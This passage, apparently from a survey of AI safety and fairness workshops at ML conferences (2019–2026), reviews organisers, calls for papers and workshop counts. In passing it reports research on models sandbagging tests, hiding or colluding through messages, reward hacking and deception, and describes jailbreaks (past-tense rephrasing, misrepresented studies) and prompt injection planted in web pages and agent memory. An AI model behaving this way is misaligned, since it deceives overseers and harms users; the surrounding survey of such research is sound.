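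Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found a similar connection in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard alignment method. People compare pairs of answers, developers train a reward model to predict those choices, and the language model learns to produce answers with a high predicted reward. The researchers proved that if people differ in ways the data doesn't record, the method in effect ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others.

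For example, suppose that 60 out of 100 people value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0.9, while the other 40 value A at 0 and B at 1. A wins 60% of the comparisons, so the reward model scores it higher. But the average value of A is 0.6, while that of B is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.94. The method has given the majority's slight preference more weight than the minority's strong one. The researchers instead estimate a range of possible scores for each answer. In their experiments, this revealed the hidden disagreement and made chatbots much less vulnerable to jailbreaks.

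In the third paper, Thomas Zollo and colleagues proposed choosing a model's instructions based on guaranteed limits on its risks, rather than on its average performance. The risks they measured included very bad answers and differences in quality between groups of users.

These papers show that the two communities sometimes have a practical reason to cooperate, because a problem in one field causes a problem in the other or the same method helps with both. They don't show that the workshop produced such work, because they were written before it took place. Later editions offer little evidence that meeting each other changed what people worked on. Eight of 60 titles referred to social bias, fairness or stereotypes in 2023, eight of 71 in 2024 and two of 25 in 2025.

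Some of the safety papers in 2024 were on topics further from FATE. Two were about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities, and one was about models that hide messages to each other in ordinary text. That year's workshop also included papers on legal liability for AI agents and on sharing the benefits of AI between countries, so it may have linked technical work with policy better than it linked safety with FATE.

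Work on both subjects continued on a small scale. SoLaR's 2025 *Accepted Papers* list includes a study by Yubin Ge and colleagues of prompts that misrepresent research in psychology and social science as evidence that stereotypes are beneficial. These prompts made several leading models considerably more biased and toxic. The technique is a jailbreak, and FATE researchers have studied this kind of harm for years.

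### Responsible Foundation Models at NeurIPS 2025

Seven weeks after SoLaR met in Montreal, NeurIPS hosted a workshop in Mexico City with a similar name, Socially Responsible and Trustworthy Foundation Models (ResponsibleFM). Its organisers promised to address "fairness, accountability, transparency, and safety" throughout the development of foundation models (ResponsibleFM (2025)). SoLaR listed the same four topics plus equity. The new workshop's name also resembles TSRML's.

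ResponsibleFM does not seem to continue either SoLaR or TSRML. None of its 14 organisers had organised TSRML or the 2023 or 2024 editions of SoLaR. They also did not name a predecessor, whereas SoLaR's organisers numbered their editions and linked to the earlier ones. SoLaR held its own third edition that autumn, so ResponsibleFM cannot be SoLaR under a new name.

The call is closer to TSRML in substance. Its organisers began with how to define and measure trustworthiness, then asked for methods to improve it, such as reducing bias, watermarking a model's output and defending against attacks. They welcomed work from law, philosophy and the social sciences but did not set up a separate track for it, and they did not mention bringing the safety and FATE communities together. Papers could be up to nine pages long, compared with five for SoLaR. Submissions were due on 3 November and decisions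 four days later, which left little time for careful review.

People involved in ResponsibleFM had closer ties to the older workshops. Its four advisers included Choi, who had co-organised SoLaR in 2024, and Dawn Song, an organiser of the 2022 ML safety workshop. Diyi Yang and Bengio, who had taken part in earlier editions of SoLaR, gave keynotes. Two TSRML organisers, Huan Zhang and Bo Li, co-wrote papers that the ResponsibleFM team chose for talks. ResponsibleFM organiser Arman Cohan had a paper at SoLaR that October on whether language models can reason like judges.

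In a paper that appeared at both workshops, Yuexing Hao and colleagues asked 36 trainee physicians to mark which sentences in 1,300 medical questions were relevant, and found that language models often disagreed with them. When the researchers removed the sentences that the trainees considered irrelevant, both the trainees and the models answered more accurately. The paper could appear twice because both workshops were non-archival, so adding their paper totals together would count some work twice.

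## AI safety by name, and its division into specialties

In 2024 ICML and NeurIPS each hosted a general workshop on AI safety. In 2026 neither had one on its programme, and safety researchers were choosing between workshops on narrower subjects, such as the internals of neural networks, conflicting human values or the security of AI agents. Some workshops with "safety" or "alignment" in their titles also covered subjects very different from what organisers meant by those words in 2019.

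### Two general workshops in 2024

ICML hosted the workshop *Next Generation of AI Safety* in Vienna on 26 July 2024. Unlike Safe Machine Learning in 2019 and the ML safety workshop in 2022, it had the phrase "AI safety" in its title. It had nine organisers, including Ian Kivlichan, Alex Beutel, Aleksander Madry and Shibani Santurkar. Santurkar had also helped organise Towards Trustworthy ML in 2020.

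The organisers of the workshop, held at ICML in 2024, were mainly interested in safeguards for systems that people were already using or soon would be. On the workshop's website, they listed synthetic data, content moderation and training methods among the areas that needed new techniques. They argued that open-source and personalised models were multiplying the deployments that needed protection, and that each deployment involved trade-offs between safety and efficiency.

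A content filter shows why such trade-offs are hard. Suppose one in 1,000 requests to a chatbot is harmful, and a filter blocks 95% of the harmful requests but also 1% of the harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it blocks 950 harmful ones and 9,990 harmless ones. The developer can loosen the filter, pay for a slower and more accurate one, or accept that some customers will be annoyed.

The submission site was open for only eight days, from 22 to 30 May, so most authors probably sent work that was already well under way. ICML lists 76 contributions, more than twice as many as Safe Machine Learning accepted. Organisers co-wrote four of the 76.

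The Safe Generative AI workshop was held at NeurIPS in Vancouver on 15 December 2024. Its organisers were Dianbo Liu, Ling Pan, Tailin Wu, Bonaventure Dossou, Emmanuel Bengio, Yilun Du, Dinghuai Zhang and Yoshua Bengio, who gave the opening talk. The other invited speakers were Max Tegmark, Chelsea Finn and Dawn Song.

On the workshop's website, the organisers began with a long-term concern held by many researchers, that advanced AI could put human society at risk, especially if it becomes smarter than people (NeurIPS, 2024). But the seven concerns they then listed are all about present systems: harmful or biased content, adversarial attacks, privacy and security, unfairness in generated content, the ethics of deployment, poor robustness to unfamiliar inputs, and overconfidence in what a model produces. In their call for papers, they repeated all seven as topics and added reliability, evaluation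 and safe exploration, for example in scientific discovery, but not deception or loss of control.

The papers mostly kept to the organisers' topics. NeurIPS lists 171 different posters, of which 13 have a form of the word "unlearning" in the title and eight a form of "jailbreak". A few deal with subjects closer to the organisers' opening concern, such as models that collude through hidden messages, reward hacking, and what deception looks like inside a model. Others are hard to connect with safety, including a training dataset about heart scans and a method for summarising products in sponsored search results. The organisers scheduled one week, from 2 to 9 October, to review everything.

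The organisers justified the workshop by claiming that no workshop had focused on the subject in the past two years. This is hard to accept, since SoLaR covered the safety of language models in 2023 and Next Generation of AI Safety covered most of the same topics in July. The organisers may have written the claim for their workshop proposal, before the July workshop, but it was out of date by December.

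The ICML organisers asked how to build safeguards that work in a product, while the NeurIPS organisers focused on harms and let authors choose the remedy. The topics still overlapped, since four of the nine contributed talks in Vancouver were about filters or refusals. One was about whether a model trained to refuse harmful requests still refuses when the user phrases them in the past tense. A team of 15 led by Canyu Chen took part in both workshops.

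### The specialties and their editions

Specialised workshops were already common by the time Safe Generative AI met. *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Workshops* (Salim, Han and colleagues, 2024) lists it among the 56 workshops accepted for that year's conference in Vancouver, along with Pluralistic Alignment, Towards Safe & Trustworthy Agents, Red Teaming GenAI and SoLaR. The table lists five specialties that became workshops of their own, with the editions of each.

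| Specialty | First edition | Later editions |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic interpretability | ICML 2024 | NeurIPS 2025, ICML 2026 |
| Human feedback for alignment | ICML 2024 | Apparently ICML 2025 |
| Pluralistic alignment | NeurIPS 2024 | ICML 2026 |
| Technical AI governance | ICML 2025 | ICML 2026 |
| Safety and security of agents | ICLR 2026 | ICML 2026, NeurIPS 2026 (this month) |

### Mechanistic interpretability

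Neel Nanda, Fazl Barez, Lawrence Chan, Kayo Yin, Mor Geva, Atticus Geiger and Max Tegmark organised the first workshop on the inner workings of neural networks. Jacob Steinhardt, who had organised the reliability workshops of 2016 and 2017, was a speaker. The workshop accepted papers of up to four or eight pages and also welcomed software, datasets, negative results, position pieces and clear explanations of existing work. Its prizes totalled $1,750, compared with $100,000 at the ML safety workshop in 2022.

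Nanda and Geiger stayed on for the second edition, at NeurIPS in 2025, with a largely new team that included Andy Arditi, Stefan Heimersheim, Anna Soligo, Andrew Lee, Martin Wattenberg and Sarah Wiegreffe (listed in the NeurIPS programme). In their call for papers, the organisers offered to consider any paper that argued convincingly for how it advances "our ability to use the internal states of neural networks to understand them", so a paper did not have to be about safety (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2025). The workshop attracted more than 600 people, according to ICML's *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*.

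The organisers planned the third edition, at ICML in July 2026, around a disagreement within the field between "pragmatic and ambitious approaches". Roughly, the ambitious aim is a full account of how a network works, and the pragmatic one is a set of partial methods that help with particular tasks, such as detecting when a model is lying. A partial method may be useful for safety sooner, but developers who rely on it can't be sure that it has found every problem worth worrying about.

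The organisers said that both safety and science suffer from the present lack of understanding. This makes mechanistic interpretability an unusual safety specialty, since many people could work in it without any interest in risk. It has also begun to divide. The NeurIPS 2026 list has no workshop with "mechanistic" in the title, but it includes workshops on rigorous foundations for interpretability, using interpretability to discover new knowledge in models, and interpreting agents' behaviour.

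### Human feedback for AI alignment

Researchers in this specialty study how to learn what people want from their choices, corrections and demonstrations. The standard method infers a reward from comparisons by assuming that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), where r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers. Under this assumption, people choose the higher-reward answer 73% of the time when the rewards differ by 1, and 88% of the time when they differ by 2.

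People do not follow this rule closely. Someone who skims two long answers will choose almost at random, and a system based on the rule will then rate the answers as about equally good. A better model of how people choose would help the system distinguish someone who wasn't paying attention from someone who had no preference.

The call for papers from the ICML Workshop on Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment (2024) went well beyond machine learning. Besides reinforcement learning from human feedback and AI safety, the organisers listed robotics, recommendation systems and several fields that have studied human choice for much longer. These included social choice theory (how to combine many people's preferences into one decision), operations research, behavioural economics and cognitive science.

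The organisers told reviewers that they leaned towards accepting any paper that fit the theme and had no glaring technical flaws or ethical concerns. Authors could not reply to reviews. This lenient policy suits a workshop meant to introduce several fields to each other, but it makes acceptance weak evidence of quality.

The workshop seems to have returned in 2025, when ICML hosted a day of papers on preferences and feedback. Jenny Huang and colleagues gave a talk there on how removing a handful of preferences can change the top of a language model ranking. Public rankings often rely on such comparisons, so the finding matters for how people judge models as well as how developers train them.

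No workshop at ICML or NeurIPS in 2026 has "human feedback" in its title. ICML hosted one called RL from World Feedback, and the name suggests a move from people's opinions towards the results of a system's actions. Results are easier to measure for some tasks, such as writing a program that passes its tests, but they can't replace people's opinions when the question is what people want.

### Pluralistic alignment

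Pluralistic alignment means making AI systems reflect the different and often conflicting values of many people, instead of a single standard. The first workshop's nine organisers included Mikhail Terekhov, Mitchell Gordon and Maarten Sap, according to NeurIPS's *Pluralistic Alignment Workshop*. Sap also helped organise SoLaR that weekend. At SoLaR a year earlier, Siththaranjan and colleagues had shown how ordinary feedback training can let a majority's slight preference override a minority's strong one, a typical problem in this specialty.

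For ICML's *Second Pluralistic Alignment Workshop*, on 11 July 2026, the organisers argued that current methods fail to capture the full range of values in a diverse population. They named multi-objective alignment as one possible solution. In the simplest version, developers give each of the system's answers several scores, R₁ to Rₙ, one for each value or group, and train the system to maximise the weighted sum w₁R₁ + … + wₙRₙ.

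Weighting different groups' values makes the conflict between them explicit but does not resolve it, because someone has to set the weights. If one group values frank medical advice and another values caution, the weights determine whose preference prevails when no answer satisfies both. ICML's 2026 workshop *Pluralistic Alignment* is subtitled "Aligning with the Diversity of Human Values". Its organisers' interest in governance and consensus-building follows naturally from the need to set these weights, as does their wish to combine technical work with expertise from other fields.

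FATE researchers had already spent years asking whose values a model reflects, and a paper on that question would have suited SoLaR's technical track. Here, organisers from several backgrounds framed it as an alignment problem. Of all the specialties, this one comes closest to bringing the safety and FATE communities together, as SoLaR's organisers had tried to do.

### Technical AI governance

Technical AI governance is technical work that helps governments and other institutions oversee AI, such as methods for auditing a model or checking that a developer has kept its commitments. NeurIPS hosted a related workshop in 2024, Regulatable ML, on the gaps between machine learning research and regulation. ICML hosted workshops on technical governance in 2025 and 2026.

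Clark and Hadfield's 2019 paper on private regulatory services fitted none of the subjects in the Safe Machine Learning call. It would have a more obvious venue now, especially if it included a way to measure whether an AI developer meets the standard. The call for the Trustworthy AI for Good workshop, described below, also covered governance, with more attention to public institutions.

### Agents in the Wild

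An AI agent is a system that takes actions on its own, such as browsing the web, running programs or sending messages. The specialty of agent safety and security deals with what goes wrong when developers release agents into conditions the developers do not control.

Dawn Song, Chenguang Wang, Nicholas Crispino, Ruoxi Jia, Kyle Montgomery, Yujin Potter, Vincent Siu and Zhun Wang organised the first Agents in the Wild workshop, at ICLR in Rio de Janeiro in 2026. They argued that agents differ from the usual subjects of safety research because they act autonomously and make decisions that nobody can undo (ICLR's *Agents in the Wild*). A person can ignore a chatbot's bad answer, but may not find out that an agent is deleting a customer's files until it is too late to stop it.

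Long tasks make this worse. If each step an agent takes has an independent 1% chance of being harmful, its chance of completing 100 steps without a harmful one is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A failure rate that might be tolerable in a chatbot is therefore far too high for an agent that works unsupervised for hours.

The Workshop on Agents in the Wild (2026) was, according to its organisers, the first dedicated venue for agent safety. That claim is doubtful unless they meant only agents already deployed in the real world, because NeurIPS had held Towards Safe & Trustworthy Agents in 2024. They listed twelve topics in their call, including alignment, security, privacy, hallucination, interpretability, fairness, evaluation, coordination between agents, and ethics and governance. These are roughly the topics of a general safety workshop, applied to one kind of system. The workshop accepted papers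 of up to ten pages and had a separate track for four-page papers.

The first edition's organisers received 235 submissions and expected 800 people. They could report only an expected audience because ICML accepted a second edition on 1 April, before the first had taken place. Chenguang Wang, Montgomery and Zhun Wang remained as organisers, and Xinyun Chen, Wenbo Guo, Yizhou Sun, Yiyou Sun and Jianhong Tu joined them. Chen had organised the 2021 workshop for security and safety researchers with Song, who was now a speaker.

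ICML's *The Second Workshop on Agents in the Wild* (2026) kept the same twelve topics word for word, but its new organisers updated the reasons. They gave the example of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people had used to set up communities where agents interact with little human intervention. The organisers thought this both amplified old weaknesses and created new ones in coordination between agents.

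The third edition will take place at NeurIPS in Sydney this month. Its organisers emphasise agents' persistent memory and access to outside tools, and write that the risks "are no longer hypothetical" (NeurIPS's *The Third Workshop on Agents in the Wild*). Tools and memory make an older attack more serious. In 2022 Perez and Ribeiro showed that a user could make GPT-3 abandon its task by typing a new instruction. An agent can pick up such an instruction from an attacker's web page, carry it out with its tools, and store it in memory, where it may affect later tasks for other people.

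Three editions in under a year is unusual. ICLR's chairs tried to avoid repeating topics, speakers and organisers across their 2026 workshops, but the chairs of each conference consider only their own programme. A team with a popular subject can therefore apply to all three conferences.

### No general safety workshop in 2026

None of ICML's 44 workshops or the 102 on the NeurIPS list for 2026 is on AI safety in general. Two workshop titles at each conference contain the word "safety". Agents in the Wild is one of the two at both conferences. The other is a workshop on compositional learning (systems that combine simpler parts or concepts) at ICML and a workshop on child safety at NeurIPS.

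ICLR's announcement of its 40 workshops for 2026 lists agentic systems and alignment among their themes. *Principled Design for Trustworthy AI* seems to have been the closest to a general safety workshop. Its organisers wanted to unite work on interpretability, robustness, uncertainty and safety across text, images, sound and time series. They gave health care, autonomous driving and legal decisions as examples. Like earlier workshops on trustworthy machine learning, it covered safety as one property among several.

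The chairs have not directly explained why there are no general safety workshops, but their advice to applicants suggests a likely reason. ICML warned that "AI Safety" would probably not make a proposal stand out. The NeurIPS chairs do not mention safety, but Zamzmi and colleagues write that they had found only a few past proposals too narrow and many too broad, and would "prefer to see more focused workshops". They attribute the broad proposals to a tendency to overreach.

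Competition made such preferences more important. Workshop proposals to ICML rose from about 150 in 2025 to 247 in 2026. When a previous team and a new one proposed the same subject, Neu and Paquette chose between them case by case. At least 60 proposals had some form of "agentic AI" in the title, often with overlapping aims and even the same invited speakers, and only a handful were accepted. A general safety proposal would have overlapped with several others.

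However, neither conference reports how many general safety proposals it rejected. Organisers may have stopped submitting them, either because they had read the advice or because their own interests had become more specific. The size of the subject probably contributed too. The chairs want workshops to generate discussion, and an audience faced with 171 posters on topics ranging from watermarks to deception has little in common to discuss.

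The specialties also differ in how narrow they are. Mechanistic interpretability is defined by a method and pluralistic alignment by a problem. Agents in the Wild is defined by a type of system and is open to almost any safety question about it. General safety workshops have therefore partly continued under the name of the systems most people were building in 2026.

### Child Safety in AI

Three workshops in 2026 raise the question of how broadly to define "safety". The organisers of Safe Machine Learning in 2019 and of the ML safety workshop in 2022 published definitions that provide a useful standard. The 2019 definition covered whether a system has the right purpose, withstands disturbance and remains under people's control. The 2022 definition added detecting malicious use and using machine learning against wider risks.

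The Workshop on Child Safety in AI will take place in Atlanta on 12 December. Its organisers are Aashiq Muhamed, Rebecca Portnoff, Virginia Smith, Andrew Strait, Vinith Suriyakumar, Ashia Wilson and Campbell Wilson. NeurIPS's *Child Safety in AI* (2026) lists 21 contributions. *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, which Portnoff and Smith wrote with six others, describes 15 open problems for researchers in preventing people from using AI to sexually abuse or exploit children.

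Most of the 15 would be familiar to anyone who had attended a safety workshop. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues want watermarks that survive tampering, filters that recognise harmful requests, models that resist harmful fine-tuning, and ways to remove what a model has learned. For resisting fine-tuning, they point to self-destructing models, which Mitchell and colleagues presented at the New Frontiers in Adversarial Machine Learning workshop in 2022.

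The new difficulty is that the usual research methods are illegal or harmful in this area. Researchers normally test a safeguard by trying to make the model produce the forbidden output. Here that output would be child sexual abuse material, so a successful test would be a crime. Most organisations cannot lawfully hold examples to train a detector on, and no public benchmark exists. Viewing this material can also cause lasting psychological harm. The paper therefore recommends audits that produce no images and experiments on harmless stand-in concepts.

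Kale and colleagues also require a higher standard of proof. Approximate unlearning methods remove a concept with high probability, which might satisfy a company worried about copyright. Kale and colleagues want exact unlearning, a guarantee that the abusive images have no effect on the model's output. The sure way to achieve this is to retrain the model from scratch without them, at great expense. Even that may not be enough, because a model can combine two separately harmless subjects into an abusive image. In June the group published another version of the argument, *Position* (2026), whose title refers specifically to AI-generated abuse material.

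The 2022 organisers would have welcomed many of these papers. They listed malicious use under monitoring and accepted a study of how easily people could get around Stable Diffusion's image filter. The 2019 call did not list misuse of a system that works as designed, though a paper on interpretability or worst-case robustness might have fit. Research on how children react to chatbots would have been hard to fit into the workshop in either year. The contributors in Atlanta include Celeste Kidd, a developmental psychologist, and Solon Barocas, who reviewed papers for the 2019 workshop.

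### Trustworthy AI for Good

A team of 16 that included Terry Jingchen Zhang, Zhijing Jin, Rada Mihalcea, Milind Tambe and David Lie held Trustworthy AI for Good at ICML in Seoul on 10 July 2026. They wanted to connect the AI safety community with people who work on AI for social good and on governance. According to ICML's *Trustworthy AI for Good Workshop*, safety researchers often study what a single model can do, while the others study what models do once large populations use them.

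The call for papers for ICML's *Trustworthy AI for Good* (2026) listed four main topics. One was the evaluation, monitoring and alignment of models, a standard topic at safety workshops. The others were evidence that AI brings real benefits, the detection of disinformation and manipulation, and the accountable use of AI in government. The workshop also had special themes on public debate and on cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems and people can negotiate, keep commitments and resolve conflicts. The Cooperative AI Foundation sponsored a prize and travel support for papers on cooperative AI.

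The organisers recruited 237 reviewers and encouraged authors to submit even if they were unsure whether their paper was suitable. Such a broad invitation goes against the conferences' advice about focus, but ICML accepted the workshop and NeurIPS has accepted another edition, in Paris this month. A broad proposal can evidently be accepted if the combination of communities is new enough.

The Paris edition moves further from the safety of individual models. The central question of NeurIPS's *Trustworthy AI for Good (AI4GOOD) Workshop* is whether AI can bring measurable public benefit while limiting risks such as the concentration of power, unequal access and dependence on a few providers. Its applications follow the United Nations Sustainable Development Goals, from health and education to climate action.

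The 2022 definition covers a surprising amount of this work. Systemic safety included using machine learning to improve public servants' decisions and to help groups cooperate, so papers on public institutions and cooperative AI would have fitted well. The 2019 organisers would have accepted the work on evaluation and fairness, and perhaps some on governance, since they accepted Clark and Hadfield's paper. Neither team asked for evidence that a health or education project does good. A study of whether an AI tutor improves exam results is useful, but it is safety research only if it also examines how the tutor could fail or do harm.

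### Dynamic Alignment in Human-AI Coupled Systems

This workshop, in Sydney on 11 December, extends the idea of alignment. NeurIPS (2026) lists its organisers as Hua Shen, Divy Thakkar, Gordon Dai, Vivek Myers, Nick Haber, Joan Bruna, Dawn Song and Yoshua Bengio. Shen and Song worked together on an earlier workshop on the same theme in April 2025. According to ICLR's *Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, its organisers considered the usual one-way approach to alignment insufficient and proposed treating it as a continuing process in which both people and AI systems adapt.

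People who use an AI system every day change their habits, their skills and sometimes their opinions. The one-way approach simplifies this by treating people's goals as fixed, so the designers' task is to make the system match them. In a coupled system, the AI influences the people whose preferences it is supposed to follow.

When people adapt to a system, it can look aligned when it isn't. Suppose a recommender always offers the same mix of news, and on each visit a reader's taste moves a tenth of the way towards that mix. After 20 visits, the gap between the reader's taste and the recommendations is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of its original size. The measured match is much better, although the recommender has learned nothing about the reader. Researchers who accept that people and AI systems should both adapt therefore need a way to distinguish healthy adaptation, such as people learning to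 check a system's answers, from manipulation.

Krueger's 2019 paper dealt with this hazard, and the organisers of Safe Machine Learning chose it for a talk. The organisers of that workshop and of its 2022 successor would all have accepted technical papers on systems that change their users. They would probably not have recognised research on how people should adapt to AI, for example by learning to question it, as safety research. That work has traditionally belonged to the study of human-computer interaction.

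NeurIPS lists 38 papers for the Sydney workshop, four of which have an organiser among their authors. The conference's 2026 rules bar organisers from submitting to their own workshop, so the chairs either allowed exceptions or did not enforce the rule strictly.

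## How many safety workshops there were, 2019 to 2026

From 2019 to 2026, at least 21 workshops at the three conferences had "safe", "safety" or "alignment" in the title, including those that NeurIPS will host this month. Sixteen of them are from the last three years. The conferences also accepted more workshops in those years, so part of the increase would probably have happened even if interest in safety had stayed the same.

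### The counting rule

The narrow count covers accepted workshops with "safe", "safety" or "alignment" (of AI with people) in the title. The wide count adds workshops whose titles refer to trustworthy or responsible AI, robustness, interpretability or governance. Robustness includes security and attacks on models, interpretability includes explainable AI, and governance includes regulation. Neither count includes workshops whose titles mention only fairness, privacy, uncertainty or reliability.

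Both counts are based on titles alone, because organisers of workshops on other subjects often mention safety in their descriptions. For example, on ICLR's page for 2026, the organisers of a workshop on world models (systems that learn to predict how their surroundings will change) promise to emphasise safety.

Two workshops were hard to classify. Representational Alignment, which ICLR hosted in 2025 and 2026, is about how similarly artificial networks and brains represent the same things. A network could closely resemble a brain and still pursue a goal that nobody wants, so the workshop is in neither count. Algorithmic Fairness Across Alignment Procedures and Agentic Systems, at ICLR in 2026, is mainly about fairness, which would not qualify by itself. It is in the narrow count because it also covers whose interests a system represents after developers have aligned it.

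The rule is strict about word forms, so it doesn't count "aligned" or "aligning". Accepting them would add two workshops to the narrow count for ICLR 2026 and one for NeurIPS 2026. The words must also describe AI, which excludes a 2026 workshop on the governance of conferences and a 2025 workshop called Aligning Reinforcement Learning Experimentalists and Theorists. The organisers of the 2025 workshop hope to align those two groups with each other.

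### Programmes with a complete list

The three conferences held or planned 24 workshop programmes from 2019 to 2026. The table covers the nine programmes that have a full official list of titles to count from. Percentages are shares of all accepted workshops.

| Programme | Accepted | Narrow count | Wide count | Titles in the narrow count | Other titles in the wide count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
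| NeurIPS 2021 | 60 | 1 (1.7%) | 5 (8.3%) | Safe and Robust Control | Robustness and Misspecification; Fairness, Causality and Robustness; Federated Learning (robustness in the subtitle); Explainable AI for Debugging |
| NeurIPS 2022 | 63 | 1 (1.6%) | 5 (7.9%) | Machine Learning Safety | TSRML; Trustworthy Embodied AI; Trustworthy Robotics; Robustness in Sequence Modeling |
| NeurIPS 2023 | 58 | 0 | 6 (10.3%) | None | SoLaR; Backdoors; XAI in Action; Multi-Agent Security; Robustness of Few-Shot Learning; Regulatable ML |
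| NeurIPS 2024 | 56 | 3 (5.4%) | 11 (19.6%) | Safe Generative AI; Safe & Trustworthy Agents; Pluralistic Alignment | SoLaR; Red Teaming GenAI; Adversarial ML; Interpretable AI; Regulatable ML; Responsible Multimodal Models; Medical Foundation Models; GenAI for Health |
| NeurIPS 2026 | 102 | 3 (2.9%) | 14 (13.7%) | Agents in the Wild; Dynamic Alignment; Child Safety in AI | Trustworthy AI for Good; Trustworthy AI Evaluation; Can We Trust the Judge?; GenAI for Health; Trustworthy Quantum ML; Language Model Security; Robust AI Systems; Interpretability as a Science; Interpretability for Discovery; Interpreting Agent Behavior; XAI4Science |
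| ICLR 2023 | 26 | 0 | 4 (15.4%) | None | Trustworthy Large-Scale Models; Trustworthy ML in Healthcare; Limited Data for Trustworthy ML; Backdoor Attacks |
| ICLR 2025 | 40 | 1 (2.5%) | 4 (10.0%) | Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment | Building Trust in LLMs; Responsible Financial AI; XAI4Science |
| ICLR 2026 | 40 | 3 (7.5%) | 4 (10.0%) | Agents in the Wild; Principled Design for Trustworthy AI; Fairness Across Alignment Procedures | Responsible Financial AI |
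| ICML 2026 | 44 | 3 (6.8%) | 9 (20.5%) | Agents in the Wild; Compositional Learning; Pluralistic Alignment | Trustworthy AI for Good; Technical AI Governance; Mechanistic Interpretability; Memorization and Trustworthy Models; What Counts as Trustworthy?; Trustworthy Video Generation |

Two of the lists are shorter than the announced totals. Sedghi and colleagues announced 63 workshops for NeurIPS 2022 but list 59, plus one marked as cancelled. Neu and Paquette list 43 of ICML's 44. The shares use the announced totals, so they could be a little too low if any of the missing titles are safety workshops.

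### What changed at NeurIPS

NeurIPS offers the best comparison over time because it has four complete lists in a row. It accepted 63 workshops in 2022, 58 in 2023 and 56 in 2024. Over the same period the wide count rose from five to 11, and its share of the programme from 8% to 20%. Since the total number of workshops fell, safety and related subjects must have taken places that other subjects would have had.

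Almost all of the rise came in 2024. In the three lists from 2021 to 2023, the wide count included 16 of 181 workshops, or 8.8%. In 2024 it included 11 of 56. If each place in 2024 had independently had an 8.8% chance of going to such a workshop, the expected number would be about five, and the probability of 11 or more would be about 1%. Chairs do not fill places independently, so that probability is only a rough guide, but chance is an unlikely explanation for the rise. The narrow count rose from none to three, too few to say much about a trend.

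Workshops on large models account for four of the five additional workshops in 2024. Six of the 11 titles that year refer to generative AI, foundation models or language models, compared with two of the six in 2023. Two of the 2024 workshops on large models are about medicine, and without them the share of safety workshops would still be 16%. Salim and colleagues, who chaired the 2024 selection, had more strong proposals on language models than they could accept. Some organisers may therefore have chosen trust or safety to set their proposals apart, though their own interest in the subject would explain the titles just as well.

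NeurIPS has accepted 102 workshops for 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2024. The wide count, which covers safety and its neighbouring subjects, has risen to 14, but its share of all workshops has fallen to 14%. At its 2024 share, it would be 20. The narrow count is three in both years, so its share has roughly halved.

The comparison with 2022 is more favourable. If safety workshops had kept their 2022 share, a programme of 102 workshops would include about eight in the wide count. The larger programme therefore accounts for three of the nine added since 2022, and safety's larger share of it accounts for the other six.

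### New words in old series

ICLR and NeurIPS both have complete workshop lists for 2023 and 2026. Their combined wide count rose from 10 of 84 workshops in 2023 to 18 of 142 in 2026, so the share hardly changed, from 12% to 13%. The narrow count rose from zero to six. At these two conferences, the words "safety" and "alignment" became more common in workshop titles, while the wider group of related subjects grew only about as fast as the programme.

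Some of the change in wording happened within existing themes. The first workshop on compositional learning, at NeurIPS in 2024, was subtitled "Perspectives, Methods, and Paths Forward" and is in neither count. The second, at ICML in 2026, is in the narrow count because its subtitle was "Safety, Interpretability, and Agents". Workshops with titles beginning "Algorithmic Fairness" also moved in and out of the counts. The one at NeurIPS in 2021 is in the wide count because it mentioned robustness, those from 2022 to 2024 are in neither, and the one at ICLR in 2026 is in the narrow count because of "alignment".

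A new subtitle may reflect new content, so these two cases are not necessarily errors, but they show how much a few words can change a small count. The narrow count for 2026 is nine workshops across the three conferences, and it would be seven without these two. Three of the nine are editions of Agents in the Wild, so the nine include only seven different workshops.

The rule also misses relevant workshops. Lock-LLM, at NeurIPS in 2025, was about preventing people from copying or altering language models without permission, including for malicious purposes, but its title contains none of the rule's keywords. The rule does count Safe and Robust Control of Uncertain Systems, held in 2021, although its title could equally belong to an engineering conference.

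### Programmes without a complete list

We found no complete list for the other 15 programmes. The next table includes only the workshops we know took place, so its figures are minimums.

| Programme | In the narrow count | Others in the wide count |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2019 | Safe Machine Learning | None known |
| ICML 2019 | None known | Uncertainty and Robustness; Security and Privacy |
| NeurIPS 2019 | Safety and Robustness in Decision Making | None known |
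| ICLR 2020 | None known | Towards Trustworthy ML |
| ICML 2020 | None known | Uncertainty and Robustness |
| NeurIPS 2020 | None known | None known |
| ICLR 2021 | Security and Safety in ML Systems | Responsible AI |
| ICML 2021 | None known | Uncertainty and Robustness; Socially Responsible ML |
| ICLR 2022 | None known | Socially Responsible ML |
| ICML 2022 | None known | New Frontiers in Adversarial ML |
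| ICML 2023 | None known | None known |
| ICLR 2024 | None known | None known |
| ICML 2024 | Next Generation of AI Safety; Human Feedback for AI Alignment | Mechanistic Interpretability |
| ICML 2025 | None known | Technical AI Governance; Memorization and Trustworthy Models |
| NeurIPS 2025 | Safe-Assured Robotic Systems | ResponsibleFM; Mechanistic Interpretability; Regulatable ML; GenAI for Health; Biosecurity Safeguards |

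The 2025 workshop Biosecurity Safeguards for Generative AI is another borderline case. It is not in the narrow count, because "safe" appears only as part of "safeguards", but it is in the wide count, because protecting a model against misuse is close enough to security. NeurIPS met in Mexico City and San Diego that year. NeurIPS (2025) lists all eight Mexico City workshops, but the San Diego list is incomplete. Two of the Mexico City workshops, Safe-Assured Robotic Systems and ResponsibleFM, are in the wide count.

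Adding both tables together gives these minimums for each year:

| Year | Narrow count, at least | Wide count, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2 | 4 |
| 2020 | 0 | 2 |
| 2021 | 2 | 9 |
| 2022 | 1 | 7 |
| 2023 | 0 | 10 |
| 2024 | 5 | 14 |
| 2025 | 2 | 12 |
| 2026 | 9 | 27 |

Only the 2026 row uses complete lists from all three conferences, so the final jump looks larger than it was. The missing lists almost certainly contain more workshops. For example, NeurIPS (2024) describes that year's New Frontiers in Adversarial Machine Learning as the third edition, after ones in 2022 and 2023. The 2023 edition is on neither the NeurIPS nor the ICLR list, so it was probably at ICML, where the 2022 edition was held.

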